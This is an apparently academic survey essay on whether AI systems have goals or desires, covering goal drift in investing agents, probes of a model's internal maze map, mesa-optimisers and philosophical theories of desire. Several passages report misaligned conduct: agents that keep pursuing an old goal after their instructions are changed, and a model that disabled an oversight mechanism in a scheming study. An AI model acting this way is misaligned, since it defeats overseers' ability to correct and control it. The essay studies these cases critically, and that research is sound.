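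In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with a more explicit prompt and newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Over 30 rounds of investing, the newer models showed almost no drift, while the older GPT-4o mini still drifted. But when newer models took over a portfolio and conversation from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted, many continued in the wrong direction. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the original goal.

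Some models correctly identified the goal but didn't fully act on it. When the goal changed from lowering emissions to making a profit, they put new money into profitable stocks but didn't sell the environmental stocks they already held. These models had rebalanced their holdings in other runs, so the failure doesn't look like a simple lack of ability.

In another version, Menon and colleagues changed the goal by editing the system prompt but left the record of the model's earlier investments unchanged. Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually kept pursuing the old goal when it ran without extended reasoning, and usually switched when it ran with it. Without extended reasoning, the model did badly at pursuing the goal in its current instructions, but it pursued its earlier goal very persistently, so a low score for one goal may accompany strong pursuit of another.

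Drift is hard to catch as it happens because each step can look plausible by itself, as *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out. Long tasks can also go wrong more abruptly. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, describes tests in which models ran a simulated vending-machine business. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model fell into a loop in some runs and rarely recovered. These breakdowns were not clearly related to how full the model's working memory was.

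### Consistent and random errors

If a model fails in the same way every time, it may be pursuing the wrong goal. If it fails differently each time, that explanation is less likely. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measure the difference with a standard formula from statistics:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance is how much its answers differ from each other. *Error-incoherence* is variance divided by error, where error is bias² plus variance. Suppose the correct answer to a question is 10. A model that always answers 8 has a bias² of 4 and no variance, so its incoherence is 0. A model that answers 7 half the time and 11 the other half has an average of 9, so its bias² is 1, its variance is 4, and its incoherence is 4/5, or 0.8.

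Hägele and colleagues applied versions of this measure to science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually collecting at least 30 answers to each question. The models included Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini. Incoherence rose with the length of the models' reasoning or the number of actions they took, partly because harder questions take longer. But longer attempts were also more incoherent than shorter attempts at the same question, though both were about equally accurate.

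Larger models in the Qwen3 family were less incoherent on easy questions. On the hardest questions they tended to be more incoherent, though this trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

That conclusion depends on what the training rewarded. These tasks had clear correct answers, and Hägele and colleagues don't think the models' training had rewarded the wrong thing in any important way. They expect bias to dominate when training does reward the wrong thing. Consistent errors can also arise when the reward is correct. The CoinRun agent was rewarded only for reaching the coin, but after the coin was moved, the agent ran past it in level after level.

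Whether a model repeats the same wrong answer or gives different ones doesn't show why it is wrong. A model that has learned a false fact will give the same wrong answer every time without having a wrong goal, and one that doesn't know the answer may guess differently each time while trying to get it right.

Lack of effort can also look like randomness. If a model measures the 9 cm and 8 cm blocks only once each, it picks the wrong one 20% of the time. Counting a right choice as 1 and a wrong one as 0, its bias² is 0.04 and its variance is 0.16. Its incoherence, the share of total error due to variance, is therefore 0.8, even though the model stops measuring too early in every run. If it took five readings of each block, it would be wrong only 3% of the time, but its incoherence would rise to 0.97. An increase in incoherence may therefore mean only that a model has reduced its consistent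 error by a larger proportion than its random error.

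## Looking for goals inside the system

If a model measures each block only once, we can't tell from its results whether it considered a second reading and decided against it, or never considered one. We would have to know how it chose. On a structural definition, how a system chooses also determines whether it has a goal at all. Such definitions typically require the system to contain a representation of the target, a model of what different actions would lead to, and a process that picks an action by comparing the expected results with the target.

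### Search and stored rules

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an *optimiser* as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective explicitly represented within the system. A program controlling the simulated mouse could meet this definition by working out where each of the four moves leads, counting the steps from there to the cheese, and choosing the move with the lowest count. A program with the rule "if the cheese is on the left, go left" doesn't meet it, even if it makes the same moves.

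Hubinger and colleagues distinguish a system's purpose, which is what it is optimised to do, from its goal, which is what it optimises for. A bottle cap has a purpose but no goal. The same is true of most networks that classify images, because training searches for weights that produce few errors, but the finished network generally doesn't search for anything. Training could also produce a *mesa-optimiser*, their term for a network that runs a search of its own. The objective of that search is the *mesa-objective*. If we could find the mesa-objective, we could tell which of several goals that fit the same behaviour the network has.

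According to a footnote in the paper, it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for having a coherent objective. Everyday examples give reason to doubt both. A driver who brakes when a child runs into the road wants to avoid hitting the child, but she probably hasn't compared several plans. A sat-nav compares routes, but few people would say it wants to reach the motorway in the sense that its driver does.

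### Two automata that accept the same strings

*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* explains the difference between behavioural and structural definitions with an analogy from computer science. An automaton reads a string of symbols one at a time, changes its state after each symbol, and accepts or rejects the string at the end. A deterministic automaton has exactly one possible next state at each step. A nondeterministic one may have several, and accepts the string if any possible path ends in an accepting state.

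For every nondeterministic automaton there is a deterministic one that accepts exactly the same strings, so we can't tell which kind an automaton is from the strings it accepts. But the deterministic one may be much larger. To recognise strings of 0s and 1s whose tenth symbol from the end is a 1, a nondeterministic automaton needs 11 states and a deterministic one needs 1,024.

The essay calls an automaton *behaviourally* nondeterministic if a nondeterministic model is the simpler description of what it accepts, and *mechanistically* nondeterministic if its internal mechanism allows several possible next states. Similarly, a system is behaviourally goal-directed if a goal predicts its actions better than other explanations do, and mechanistically goal-directed if we can divide its internals into a goal and a process that pursues it.

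The essay conjectures that behavioural goal-directedness implies the mechanistic kind when the goals are complicated enough and the environments varied enough. This might be true because, as with the automata, a set of fixed reactions that covered every environment could be enormous. The essay does not settle how much planning a system could store in advance as rules of thumb. It also no longer requires a goal-directed system to look ahead, because a far-sighted planner and a short-sighted one may differ only in the rate at which they discount later rewards.

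### The case for behaviour alone

Some alignment researchers think a definition of goal-directedness shouldn't mention a system's internals, because we want to know whether the system is safe and useful, and that depends on what it does. If two systems would act identically in every situation, they are equally dangerous, so a definition that called only one of them goal-directed would not help predict danger.

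One defender of this view conceded in a forum discussion that we may need to think about the inside of a system to work out which features of its behaviour matter, and that people have usually found it harder to compute complex properties from behaviour alone. Dennett, too, expected versatile behaviour to require an efficient inner organisation.

The argument is sound if it covers behaviour in every possible situation, but nobody ever observes all of that behaviour. Suppose two Go programs choose the same moves in a thousand test positions, but one searches through possible continuations while the other only reacts to the board. Knowing which one searches helps us predict what each will do in an unusual position, so even someone who cares only about behaviour has a reason to look inside. A structural definition can't ignore behaviour either, because a represented target that never affects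 what a system does isn't its goal in any useful sense.

### A map inside a language model

Arghal and colleagues studied both the behavior and the internal activity of GPT-OSS-20B as it moved through grids. OpenAI has published the model's weights, so researchers can record what happens inside it. The grids ranged from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares and from open rooms to mazes without loops, and the model received the whole grid before every move. Its moves were optimal 97.3% of the time on the smallest grids and 78.7% on the largest. It performed no worse on rotated or reflected grids, but useless keys distracted it.

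Arghal and colleagues recorded the model's activity at the end of the prompt, before it began to reason. They then trained *probes*, small classifiers that take this activity and the coordinates of a square and predict whether the square contains the agent, the goal, a wall or open floor. A non-linear probe was right about 70% of the time overall and 75.7% of the time on 11 × 11 grids, where a linear probe was right only 39.1% of the time. They conclude that the model encodes the grid non-linearly.

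The linear probe was at a disadvantage, though, because it could not represent a goal whose location differs from grid to grid. It adds a contribution from the model's activity to a contribution from the square's coordinates, so a change in the activity changes the score for "goal" by the same amount in every square. Training a separate linear probe for each square would be a fairer comparison.

How accurately a probe locates the agent and the goal is better evidence of a map than the percentage of squares it labels correctly, because many squares are easy to guess. The non-linear probe's best guesses were on average less than two steps from the true positions, even on 15 × 15 grids, where two random squares are roughly nine steps apart. The probe typically labelled several neighbouring squares as the goal, so the map it recovered was blurred. It was also less reliable at identifying walls.

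#### Mistakes that make sense on the map

Arghal and colleagues then worked out the best moves on the decoded map and found that 82.5% of the model's actual moves were among them. Of the moves that were mistakes in the real grid, on average 57.9% were optimal on the decoded map, ranging from 37.4% in the densest mazes to 88.4% in nearly open grids.

A behavioural test counts every such move against the model. But if the model's map places the goal two squares too far to the left, a step to the left may be the right move for a system that wants to reach the goal and is slightly wrong about the goal's location. GD separates effort from ability by testing a model on parts of its task, while the decoded map offers an explanation for individual moves.

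The figure needs a comparison before we can say how many mistakes wrong beliefs explain. Arghal and colleagues also report the reverse statistic, the share of moves that were mistakes on the decoded map but optimal in the real grid. From the two statistics we can calculate how often the model's move was right on only one of them:

| Grid size | Optimal only on the decoded map | Optimal only in the real grid |
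|---|---|---|
| 7 × 7 | 1.3% of all moves | 8.6% of all moves |
| 15 × 15 | 12.8% | 13.1% |

On small grids, when the model's move fits only one of the real grid and the decoded map, it usually fits the real grid, so the model must have information that the probe misses. On the largest grids, the two do about equally well. Some mistakes will fit the decoded map by coincidence, since in an open room two of the four directions often lead towards the goal. We could estimate how many by moving the goal on the real map a step or two in a random direction and counting the mistakes that become optimal. If far fewer than 57.9% of them did, the probe would be revealing something about the model's beliefs.

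Arghal and colleagues suggest that the decoded map does worse because it reduces a blurred location to a single square. When they allowed 3, 5 or 10 candidate positions, the decoded maps accounted for more of the moves than the real grid did. But this is weak evidence, because with more candidates, more moves will be optimal for at least one of them.

#### Plans before and after reasoning

Another probe predicted the model's next ten moves all at once. It got the first move right 66.5% of the time using activity from after the model had reasoned, compared with 41.5% using activity from before. For the first five moves together, the probe did slightly better with activity from before the reasoning, getting all five right 7.3% of the time. Random guesses would all be right about once in a thousand tries, although guessing five moves in a straight line would do better. Accuracy in reading the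 map fell from 75% before reasoning to 60% after. Arghal and colleagues think reasoning may shift the model's activity from the general layout to the next move.

#### Reading a map and changing it

A probe can read information that the model doesn't use. Similarly, a thermostat's display may show the room temperature correctly but not be connected to the switch that controls the heater. To find out whether the heater depends on the display, we have to change the reading and see whether the heater responds.

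Arghal and colleagues used *activation patching*, in which they copied internal activity from one run into another. The second run used a 7 × 7 grid with the agent or the goal in a different place. They chose pairs of grids that required different moves, both of which the model got right. Replacing the activity in just one of three layers didn't change the model's move in any of 456 runs. Replacing it in all layers at once did change the move, provided they replaced it at the text of the grid or immediately before the answer. In a control with pairs of grids that required the same move, patching left all 144 moves unchanged.

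Success with all layers at once doesn't show that the model uses the particular map the probe found. Replacing everything the model has computed from the text of the grid is almost the same as showing it another grid, and we already knew that its moves depend on the grid. Replacing everything just before the answer is close to giving it another answer. The failures with single layers don't show that the map is unused either, because the same information may be spread over many layers, and the unchanged copies may be enough to produce the original move.

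Even if the model used the map to choose its moves, the map would not by itself be a goal. The probe finds the square marked as the goal in much the same way as it finds the agent's own square, and a model told to avoid the goal square would also need to represent its position. To find what makes the square a target, researchers could change the instruction from "reach" to "avoid" while keeping the grid the same, and look for activity that changes with the instruction. They could then test whether altering that activity reverses the model's moves.

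### Changing a target from inside

*Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* proposes using interventions to test whether a system has mechanisms that store and stabilise information about a goal, or only appears to have a goal. Researchers have made interventions of this general kind in a few systems.

In 2023, Ulisse Mini and colleagues studied a network that had learned to move a mouse through mazes to a piece of cheese. They found eleven channels, groups of units in one layer, that tracked the position of the cheese. By changing the activity in these channels, they could partly control where the mouse went without moving the cheese. In 2025, Thomas Bush and colleagues found plans inside a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, even though nobody had built a planner into it. They changed the network's behaviour by altering those plans.

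Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic found target words represented inside a language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, as it wrote rhyming verse. Before it began the second line of a couplet, the model had already activated words that could end it, such as "rabbit" to rhyme with "grab it". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model ended the line with "habit". When they put in "green", it wrote a line that led up to "green".

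The verse example comes close to meeting the three conditions that Sen Sharma and colleagues set for a goal. The target word is present in the model before the line begins, and different target words lead the model to write different lines. The goal lasts for only one line, but altering it changed what the model wrote leading up to the target word. Nobody has shown a comparable effect for the map in GPT-OSS-20B.

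### A thousand small networks

Rajcic and Søgaard argue that looking for goals in a system's internal states is a mistake. They trained up to 1,000 small linear networks to sort points into two groups, each on one of two tasks. The points for the two tasks came from bell-shaped distributions with different centres and spreads. They then tested whether a linear or a non-linear classifier could tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. Neither did better than chance.

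They admit that the type of classifier may be the cause, but think there is a deeper reason. A goal can be *multiply realisable*, meaning that different systems, or even different parts of one system, can implement it in entirely different ways. If so, there may be no common sign of the goal for a probe to learn.

This could happen in a linear network with more than one layer. For example, one network might multiply its input by 2 and then by 3, while another multiplies it by 3 and then by 2. Their weights differ, but both networks multiply the input by 6. A classifier that sees only the separate weights may miss this, but anyone can find it by multiplying the weights together. In this case, multiple realisability makes the task harder to identify from the weights, but not impossible.

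The two tasks may also have been too similar. If the groups in one task centre on 0 and 10, and those in the other on 2 and 8, a network that divides the points at 5 solves both. No one could then tell from its weights which task it was trained on, because it would behave the same way in either case. Also, a network that sorts points isn't trying to bring about an outcome, so failing to identify its task is weak evidence about goals.

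The result also has little bearing on probes trained on a single model. Arghal and colleagues trained and tested their probes on the activity of one model, so the probes didn't have to work on other models, which might encode a map differently. Multiple realisability is a bigger problem for a universal goal detector, which would have to work on systems it wasn't trained on.

Xu and Rivera had some success with a task closer to this. They fine-tuned versions of the language model Llama 2 in two ways. Some versions were corrected on every word fragment in a text, and others on only one fragment chosen at random. A classifier trained on the models' activity could tell the two kinds of training apart, even for models trained on a different set of mathematics problems. Xu and Rivera meant the sparse corrections to be analogous to rare rewards that require looking ahead. But a model corrected on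 one random fragment doesn't have to look further ahead than a model corrected on all of them, so the classifier may have detected an effect of the training method unrelated to goals.

### Searching for something yellow

Rajcic and Søgaard also argue that a goal may not be entirely inside the system. They imagine a mouse that has learned to search for cheese but is aware only of searching for something yellow. Similarly, a therapist may tell a client that she is really looking for recognition. In their view, the environment partly determines what such a search is for, so a complete description of the searcher's inner states could still leave out the goal.

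This is a good reason not to expect a probe to find "cheese" in that mouse. It might find "yellow" instead, which would be more useful for predicting what the mouse will do when it meets a lemon. In a real case of this kind, an agent that Langosco and colleagues trained to reach a yellow line went for a yellow gem instead. To explain why the mouse searches for yellow things, we also need to know that they were usually cheese.

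### Cells that track progress

Rajcic and Søgaard turn to an experiment on mice for a biological alternative. In *A cellular basis for mapping behavioural structure*, El-Gaby, Harris and colleagues (2024) trained 13 mice to visit four places in a small maze in a fixed, repeating order, with water at each place. Each task used different places but the same loop. Experienced mice learned this structure so well that on their first round of a new task, they often went straight from the fourth place back to the first, although they had never made that journey in that task.

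Recordings from seven of the mice showed that 74% of the neurons in the medial frontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain, responded to how far the mouse had got towards the next reward. A neuron might fire when the mouse was halfway to the water, for example, regardless of where the water was or how long the journey was. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that mice can reach a goal without explicitly representing it, and that searching for a representation of a specific goal may therefore fail.

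The experiment supports only part of this conclusion. A cell that fires halfway to any reward doesn't identify which reward the mouse is heading for. But El-Gaby and colleagues found that some of these cells fire at a fixed interval in the task after a particular step, such as a visit to a particular place. Together, such cells encode the whole sequence of future steps, and the researchers could use them to predict a mouse's actions well in advance. Someone looking for one "goal neuron" would probably miss this information, because most single cells don't identify the destination.

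### Why competence requires a world model

A structural definition also requires a model of the world. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) gives a mathematical argument that capable agents must have one. It considers an agent that receives a goal as an input and acts on it. A goal may be a sequence of up to n steps, or a choice between several such sequences. For every such goal, the agent's probability of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the highest probability any agent could achieve, where δ is the agent's *failure rate*.

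Their theorem says that anyone who can give such an agent goals and watch what it does can work out how the environment responds to actions. If an action leads to a certain result with probability p, the error of the estimate is at most

√( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The mouse on the ice moves in the direction it chose with probability 0.75. If δ is 0.2 and the mouse can handle goals with 51 steps, the error is at most about 0.10. If it can handle goals with 5,001 steps, the error is less than 0.01.

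The proof uses goals that offer a choice. Suppose we tell the mouse that it can succeed either by slipping at most k times in its next hundred attempts or by slipping more than k times. Its first move has to show which it has chosen. If k is 5, a competent mouse will choose "more than k", because it slips about 25 times in a hundred. If k is 60, it will choose "at most k". We can estimate how slippery the ice is, without measuring it, by finding the value of k at which the mouse switches.

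In an experiment with 20 states and five actions, Richens and colleagues recovered an accurate model even from agents that failed completely at some goals, as long as they did well on average. They also prove that an agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action doesn't need a world model. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that can't see their whole situation. It also shows that the theorem only requires agents to handle goals that combine two subgoals, so somewhat less general agents must contain a model too.

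Here, an agent "contains" a model only in the sense that the model can be extracted from its choices. The procedure doesn't use the agent's internal activity. Block's machine, which stores every answer, would also pass, because its answers would encode the same facts about the ice. Richens and colleagues say that the theorem doesn't show that an agent uses its model to plan. The theorem therefore can't establish the kind of structure that Hubinger and colleagues require.

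The theorem also doesn't show that the agent has a goal of its own, because the tester supplies the goals. Richens and colleagues describe their result as completing a set of three. Planning uses a world model and a goal to find actions, and inverse reinforcement learning uses actions and a world model to find the goal. Their procedure uses actions and the goal to find the world model, so it can't be used to search for goals, which must already be known.

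The same world model would also be equally useful for opposite goals. A mouse that can reach the cheese or avoid it on request must know how slippery the ice is to do either, so we can't infer from this knowledge what it would do without a request. To find out, we would have to give it no instructions, see whether it still steers towards some outcome, and then look inside it for what changes when it steers towards a different one.

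## Whether "wants" is a useful or a misleading word

Suppose a mouse steers towards cheese without being asked, and researchers find the brain activity that causes this. Whether the mouse *wants* the cheese still depends on what a desire is. Philosophers have mostly taken desire to be a disposition to act, a state that drives learning from rewards, or a state connected with pleasure.

### What a desire might be

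Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), quote the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, who defines desire and belief in terms of each other. Someone desires an outcome if she is disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if her beliefs were true. She believes something if she is disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy her desires if it and her other beliefs were true. A woman who goes to the fridge for milk wants milk even if the carton is empty, because she would have got some if the carton had contained milk, as she believed.

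Philosophers often explain the difference between belief and desire by their *direction of fit*. The usual illustration comes from Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957). A man goes round a shop with a list, and a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the detective has written "butter" and the man has bought margarine, the detective should correct his notes. If the shopping list says "butter", the man should change what is in his basket. A belief is like the detective's notes because it ought to match the world, while a desire is like the shopping list because the world ought to match it.

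Direction of fit separates desires from beliefs, but even a thermostat has states with both directions of fit. Its thermometer reading is supposed to match the room, so a reading of 17 °C in a room at 19 °C is wrong. Setting the dial to 20 °C in the same room isn't an error, because the heater warms the room to match the dial.

Two thought experiments challenge the view that a desire is only a disposition to act. Warren Quinn described a man who turns on every radio he finds switched off, although he doesn't want to hear anything and sees nothing good in turning them on. He has the disposition, but it seems odd to say that he wants the radios on. Galen Strawson imagined creatures that are rooted to the ground and care a great deal about the weather. They seem to have desires, but they can't act and have no disposition to try.

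Fred Dretske connected desire with learning instead. In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), he argued that an animal desires whatever reinforces the behaviour that leads to it. Timothy Schroeder developed the idea in *Three Faces of Desire* (2004). Roughly, a rat wants pellets if getting a pellet is a reward for it, meaning that its brain's representation of getting one sets off a signal that changes how the rat will behave in future. On this view, action and pleasure are typical effects of a desire, not what it consists of. Strawson's creatures could have desires of this kind, and the man with the radios may have none.

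On the hedonic theory, to want something to be true is to be disposed to feel pleasure when it seems true. *AI Wellbeing* objects that someone could have a desire that moves her to act purely out of duty, without any pleasure. It also disputes the view that desire requires consciousness, arguing that if we met an advanced alien species, we could plausibly know that its members wanted things before we knew whether they felt anything.

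#### "Wanting" without "liking"

Experiments on rats give a better reason to distinguish pursuit from pleasure. In 1989 the neuroscientist Kent Berridge and colleagues used a toxin to destroy the cells in rats' brains that release dopamine, a chemical messenger. The rats stopped eating and drinking, and would have starved if the researchers had not fed them by tube. Rats normally lick their lips at a sweet taste and gape at a bitter one, much as human babies do. The rats without dopamine still did both when the researchers squirted small amounts of liquid into their mouths.

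Berridge calls what these rats had lost "wanting" and what they had kept "liking". He puts both words in quotation marks because he uses them more narrowly than people usually do. "Wanting" is the pull of a reward or a sign of it, not a considered wish, and "liking" is a reaction that an animal might have without conscious pleasure. In 2003 Susana Peciña and colleagues reported the opposite case, in mutant mice with extra dopamine. The mice ran more directly to a sweet reward than ordinary mice did, but they licked their lips no more than ordinary mice when they tasted it.

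Even when an animal can presumably feel pleasure, we can't infer how much it enjoys something from how hard it works to get it.

### The same systems under each theory

The theories disagree about familiar machines.

| Theory of desire | Thermostat | Chess program | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disposition to act | Yes, minimally | Yes, it acts so as to win | Only as far as its behaviour is stable |
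| Learning from reward | No | Perhaps, if it learned from its wins | Perhaps, during training |
| Pleasure | No | Almost certainly not | Only if it can feel pleasure |

A thermostat meets Stalnaker's definition if we count its temperature reading as a belief, but it may not meet Dennett's further condition that attributing beliefs and desires to it must help us predict its behavior.

On the reward theory, two chess programs can play the same moves and yet differ in whether they want to win. Engineers wrote or tuned most of the rules that Deep Blue, IBM's program of the 1990s, used to judge positions. AlphaZero, a later program from DeepMind, learned from the results of games against itself, so winning changed how it played. But it isn't clear that the reward was the program's own, because the surrounding software decided who had won. Similarly, human raters, other models or automatic tests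 supply the reward when a language model is trained. Once training ends, nothing that the model achieves changes its weights.

The fact that a model has stopped learning doesn't show that it can't want anything. If a drug stopped a thirsty man's brain from learning for an hour, he would surely still want water. A defender of the reward theory can reply that the man still has the capacity to learn and the drug only blocks it. Whether a model with fixed weights has that capacity depends on whether we count the training software as part of the system. The same choice determined whether Kenton and colleagues' trained policies were agents.

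### What philosophers say about language models

Someone who denies that language models have desires needs another explanation of the text these models produce. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024), Lederman and Mahowald examine the most developed one, which they call *bibliotechnism*. On this view, a model passes on human knowledge as a library or a photocopier does, and its text has meaning only because people meant something by the text it learned from. They show that this view can explain the meaning of even new sentences. If a program replaces the name in "Shakespeare was born in 1564" with "Plato", the new sentence is false, but its meaning still comes from the human original.

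New names are harder to explain. If a model invents a name for something it has just created and keeps using it, the name can't get its meaning from human text, because no human text used it for that thing. The model's intending the name to refer to the thing would easily explain the meaning. *Interpretationists*, who share Dennett's view of beliefs and desires, would take this as evidence that the model has beliefs and desires. Lederman and Mahowald stress that on this theory even a very simple creature could have them without being conscious or intelligent. Their example supports an intention that lasts for a conversation, which is much less than people usually mean by a desire.

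Goldstein and Levinstein divide the question into whether language models represent the world and whether they have stable dispositions to act. They think the evidence for representation is quite strong. For instance, a small model trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello encoded the state of the board so clearly that probes misread only 1.7% of squares. They are less sure about stable dispositions. Coding agents, which are language models that can run programs and edit files, pursue an objective over many steps and change their plans when something fails. But their users set the objective, each session usually starts without memories of the last, and several kinds of training and instruction influence the model in ways that may not produce a single set of goals.

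The first of these three doubts seems the weakest, since an employee can want to finish a job that her manager chose. Goldstein and Levinstein regard instability as potentially the most serious threat. If a small change in wording makes a model behave quite differently, it is hard to say that the model was using various means to one end. They suggest two replies. Each conversation may create a separate agent, so that the one playing chess wants to win and has no interest in the poem that another is writing. Or all the conversations may serve a stable goal, such as pleasing the user.

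These replies lead to different predictions. If each conversation has its own agent, we can infer little about one agent from studying another. If the model always wants to please the user, two prompts that ask for the same thing in different words should get equally pleasing answers, which we can check.

*AI Wellbeing* considers a simpler case. In a simulated town called Smallville, researchers combined a language model with files that stored each character's observations, plans and goals. One character's file included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party, and she invited the residents and asked what they would like to do there. On the dispositional theory, she wanted to hold a party. Her goal is a sentence in a file, so we could delete it to see whether the invitations stop, but most goals in a language model's weights are harder to find.

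#### One desire, a role, or a quasi-desire

In *What are large language models doing?*, Frankish (2024) explains why it seems both right and wrong to attribute desires to a chatbot. He asked ChatGPT where the novelist Balzac got married, then asked indirectly in several ways, such as where a fan should go to see the town. Anyone who assumed that ChatGPT believed the wedding took place in Berdychiv could easily have predicted the answers. But people speak because they want to inform, warn or comfort somebody, and Frankish sees no need that a language model could satisfy by informing anybody.

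His solution is to attribute a single desire, to play what he calls the *chat game*. The player receives text from an unknown source and has to reply as a cooperative human speaker would. This desire accounts for the replies without any wish to help the person who reads them. Frankish also considers the goal of predicting the next word, but thinks it would be much less useful, because we would have to know a great deal about word sequences before we could predict anything from it. Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman also treat the matter as one of interpretation in *What Does ChatGPT Want?*

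The chat game fits a 2023 chatbot better than a coding agent. Frankish says we attribute more desires to people because their words are part of a much larger pattern of behaviour. A coding agent also does more than talk. It edits files, runs tests and tries another method when the tests fail, so by his standard we may need to attribute more than one desire to it to predict its behaviour.

*Role play with large language models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) suggests treating a chatbot as playing a character, so that we can say the character deceives someone without crediting the model with human traits it lacks. The paper illustrates this with the game of twenty questions. A person chooses an object before the questions start, but a chatbot may answer consistently without having settled on one. If we regenerate its last answer, it may name a different object that also fits. Researchers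 could test for goals in the same way, by restarting an agent several times from halfway through a task and checking whether it always heads for the same outcome.

Learning to predict text would involve learning about desires. In Anthropic's example, a model continues a story in which Linda asks David for a job reference, unaware that he wants the same job. To write a plausible ending, the model has to represent what David wants. It can do this without wanting the job itself, so a probe that detects "wants the job" in the model's activity may be detecting David's desire rather than one of the model's own.

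Dung and Thormann (2026) point out that researchers use "roleplay" in many ways, some of which may contradict each other. It can mean that the model has no goals, that it has a goal of playing the part well, or that the character has goals of its own. If an agent deletes someone's files, the immediate harm to that person is the same whether or not the agent is playing a part. The distinction matters for what the agent does next, because an agent that is only playing a part should stop when the scenario changes.

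David Chalmers proposes the term *quasi-desire*. A system has a quasi-desire if we can interpret its behaviour as that of something with the corresponding desire, whether or not it has a real one. This lets people who disagree about minds discuss the same behaviour. But adding "quasi" only avoids a claim about the mind. Someone told that an agent quasi-wants to finish a task still doesn't know whether it will try another approach if somebody blocks its first.

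### What listeners infer

When we hear that somebody wants something, we usually expect several things of her at once. Each expectation needs its own kind of evidence.

| What a listener may infer | What would support it |
|---|---|
| The system will keep trying | It returns to the task after an interruption or a disturbance |
| It will find new means when the old ones fail | It takes an unfamiliar route when someone blocks the usual one |
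| It will have the same aim in new settings | It follows the outcome when we separate it from whatever used to accompany it |
| It will resist having its aim changed | It acts to prevent a change that it knows is coming |
| It feels something | Independent evidence of feeling, for which no agreed test exists in machines |

The systems discussed earlier have only some of these properties. The sat-nav keeps finding new routes but lets us change the destination. The CoinRun agent avoided obstacles in every new level but no longer headed for the coin. Berridge's rats showed signs of pleasure but made no effort.

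Resistance to change is particularly easy to misread. Without extended reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually kept to its old investment goal after Menon and colleagues had edited its instructions. It might have been resisting the change, or it may just have continued the pattern in its record of earlier trades. We could tell by announcing the edit in advance and seeing whether the model acts to block it when given a harmless way to do so, such as a box to tick.

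Soares's behaviourist sense of wanting covers the first two rows of the table. Outcome devaluation instead tests whether an action depends on the current value of its result. Someone who has established one of these and reports that the system "wants" the outcome is right in one sense, but most listeners will take the word to mean more than was shown.

### The case against the word

In *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (1976), the computer scientist Drew McDermott criticized programmers for giving parts of their programs names such as UNDERSTAND or GOAL. He called these names *wishful mnemonics*. Such a name describes what the programmer hopes the procedure will do, and makes it look as though the procedure does it. McDermott advised calling the procedure something like G0034 and seeing whether one could still convince anybody that it understood anything. He thought the name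 of the General Problem Solver, an early program that solved puzzles, had caused needless excitement, and that the program should have been called the "Local-Feature-Guided Network Searcher".

Researchers still choose the words they use to report a modern language model's behaviour, even though nobody writes a GOAL procedure into it. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares studies of AI "scheming", in which a system secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan. Researchers who had raised such animals almost as their children collected the most impressive episodes without asking how often they would occur by chance.

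The psychologist Herbert Terrace had hoped for the same result from his own chimpanzee, Nim. When he reviewed the recordings of Nim's sessions, he found that the trainers were unconsciously prompting the right signs. Nim's longest "sentence" had 16 signs and mostly repeated "give", "orange", "me" and "eat". A simpler explanation was that Nim kept signing until he got the orange.

Summerfield and colleagues find similar weaknesses in research on scheming, including reliance on anecdotes, missing control conditions and unwarranted mentalistic language. In one well-known experiment, researchers told a model to achieve its goal at all costs and that nothing else mattered. The model disabled an oversight mechanism in some runs, which showed that it could do so, but it might behave quite differently in other circumstances. Summerfield and colleagues say they want better methods because the risk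 of scheming deserves to be taken seriously.

The comparison has limits. Terrace couldn't replay an afternoon with Nim and change one of a trainer's gestures, but anyone with access to a language model can run the same scenario a thousand times with one sentence removed. Researchers can therefore correct most of these faults quickly if they look for them.

Zhou and Ackerman found that language models did not write better texts to bring about the outcomes they preferred. The models' consistent choices between pairs of outcomes make it seem natural to say that they want some more than others, but the word "want" can suggest more than the evidence supports. *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, an account of the same experiments, adds that the models wrote no better with the prospect of saving 1,000 human lives than with nothing at stake. The researchers also tracked 59 features of the texts. Exhorting the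 models moved 88.1% of these features in the direction the judges preferred, compared with 52.5%, or about chance, for outcomes the models had ranked highly.

One commenter suggested that the models could tell the scenario was fake, but the models' reasoning rarely mentioned this. Another commenter pointed to Nahum and colleagues, who had models choose between two tasks and found that the choices agreed with the models' reports of their own motivation. But the study didn't test choices between outcomes of the same task, and the researchers stopped each model before it did the chosen task. A model that says it would enjoy a task may also just be predicting that it will do the task well.

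*Do LLMs Have Desires?* recommends assuming that these models have no desires until there is evidence that they do. This goes a little further than the results support, because the models did respond to being told to try harder, as we would expect if their only desire were to play Frankish's chat game well. In that game, an instruction to write the best possible essay changes what counts as a good move, but a sponsor's donation to pandas does not change it.

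### What we lose without it

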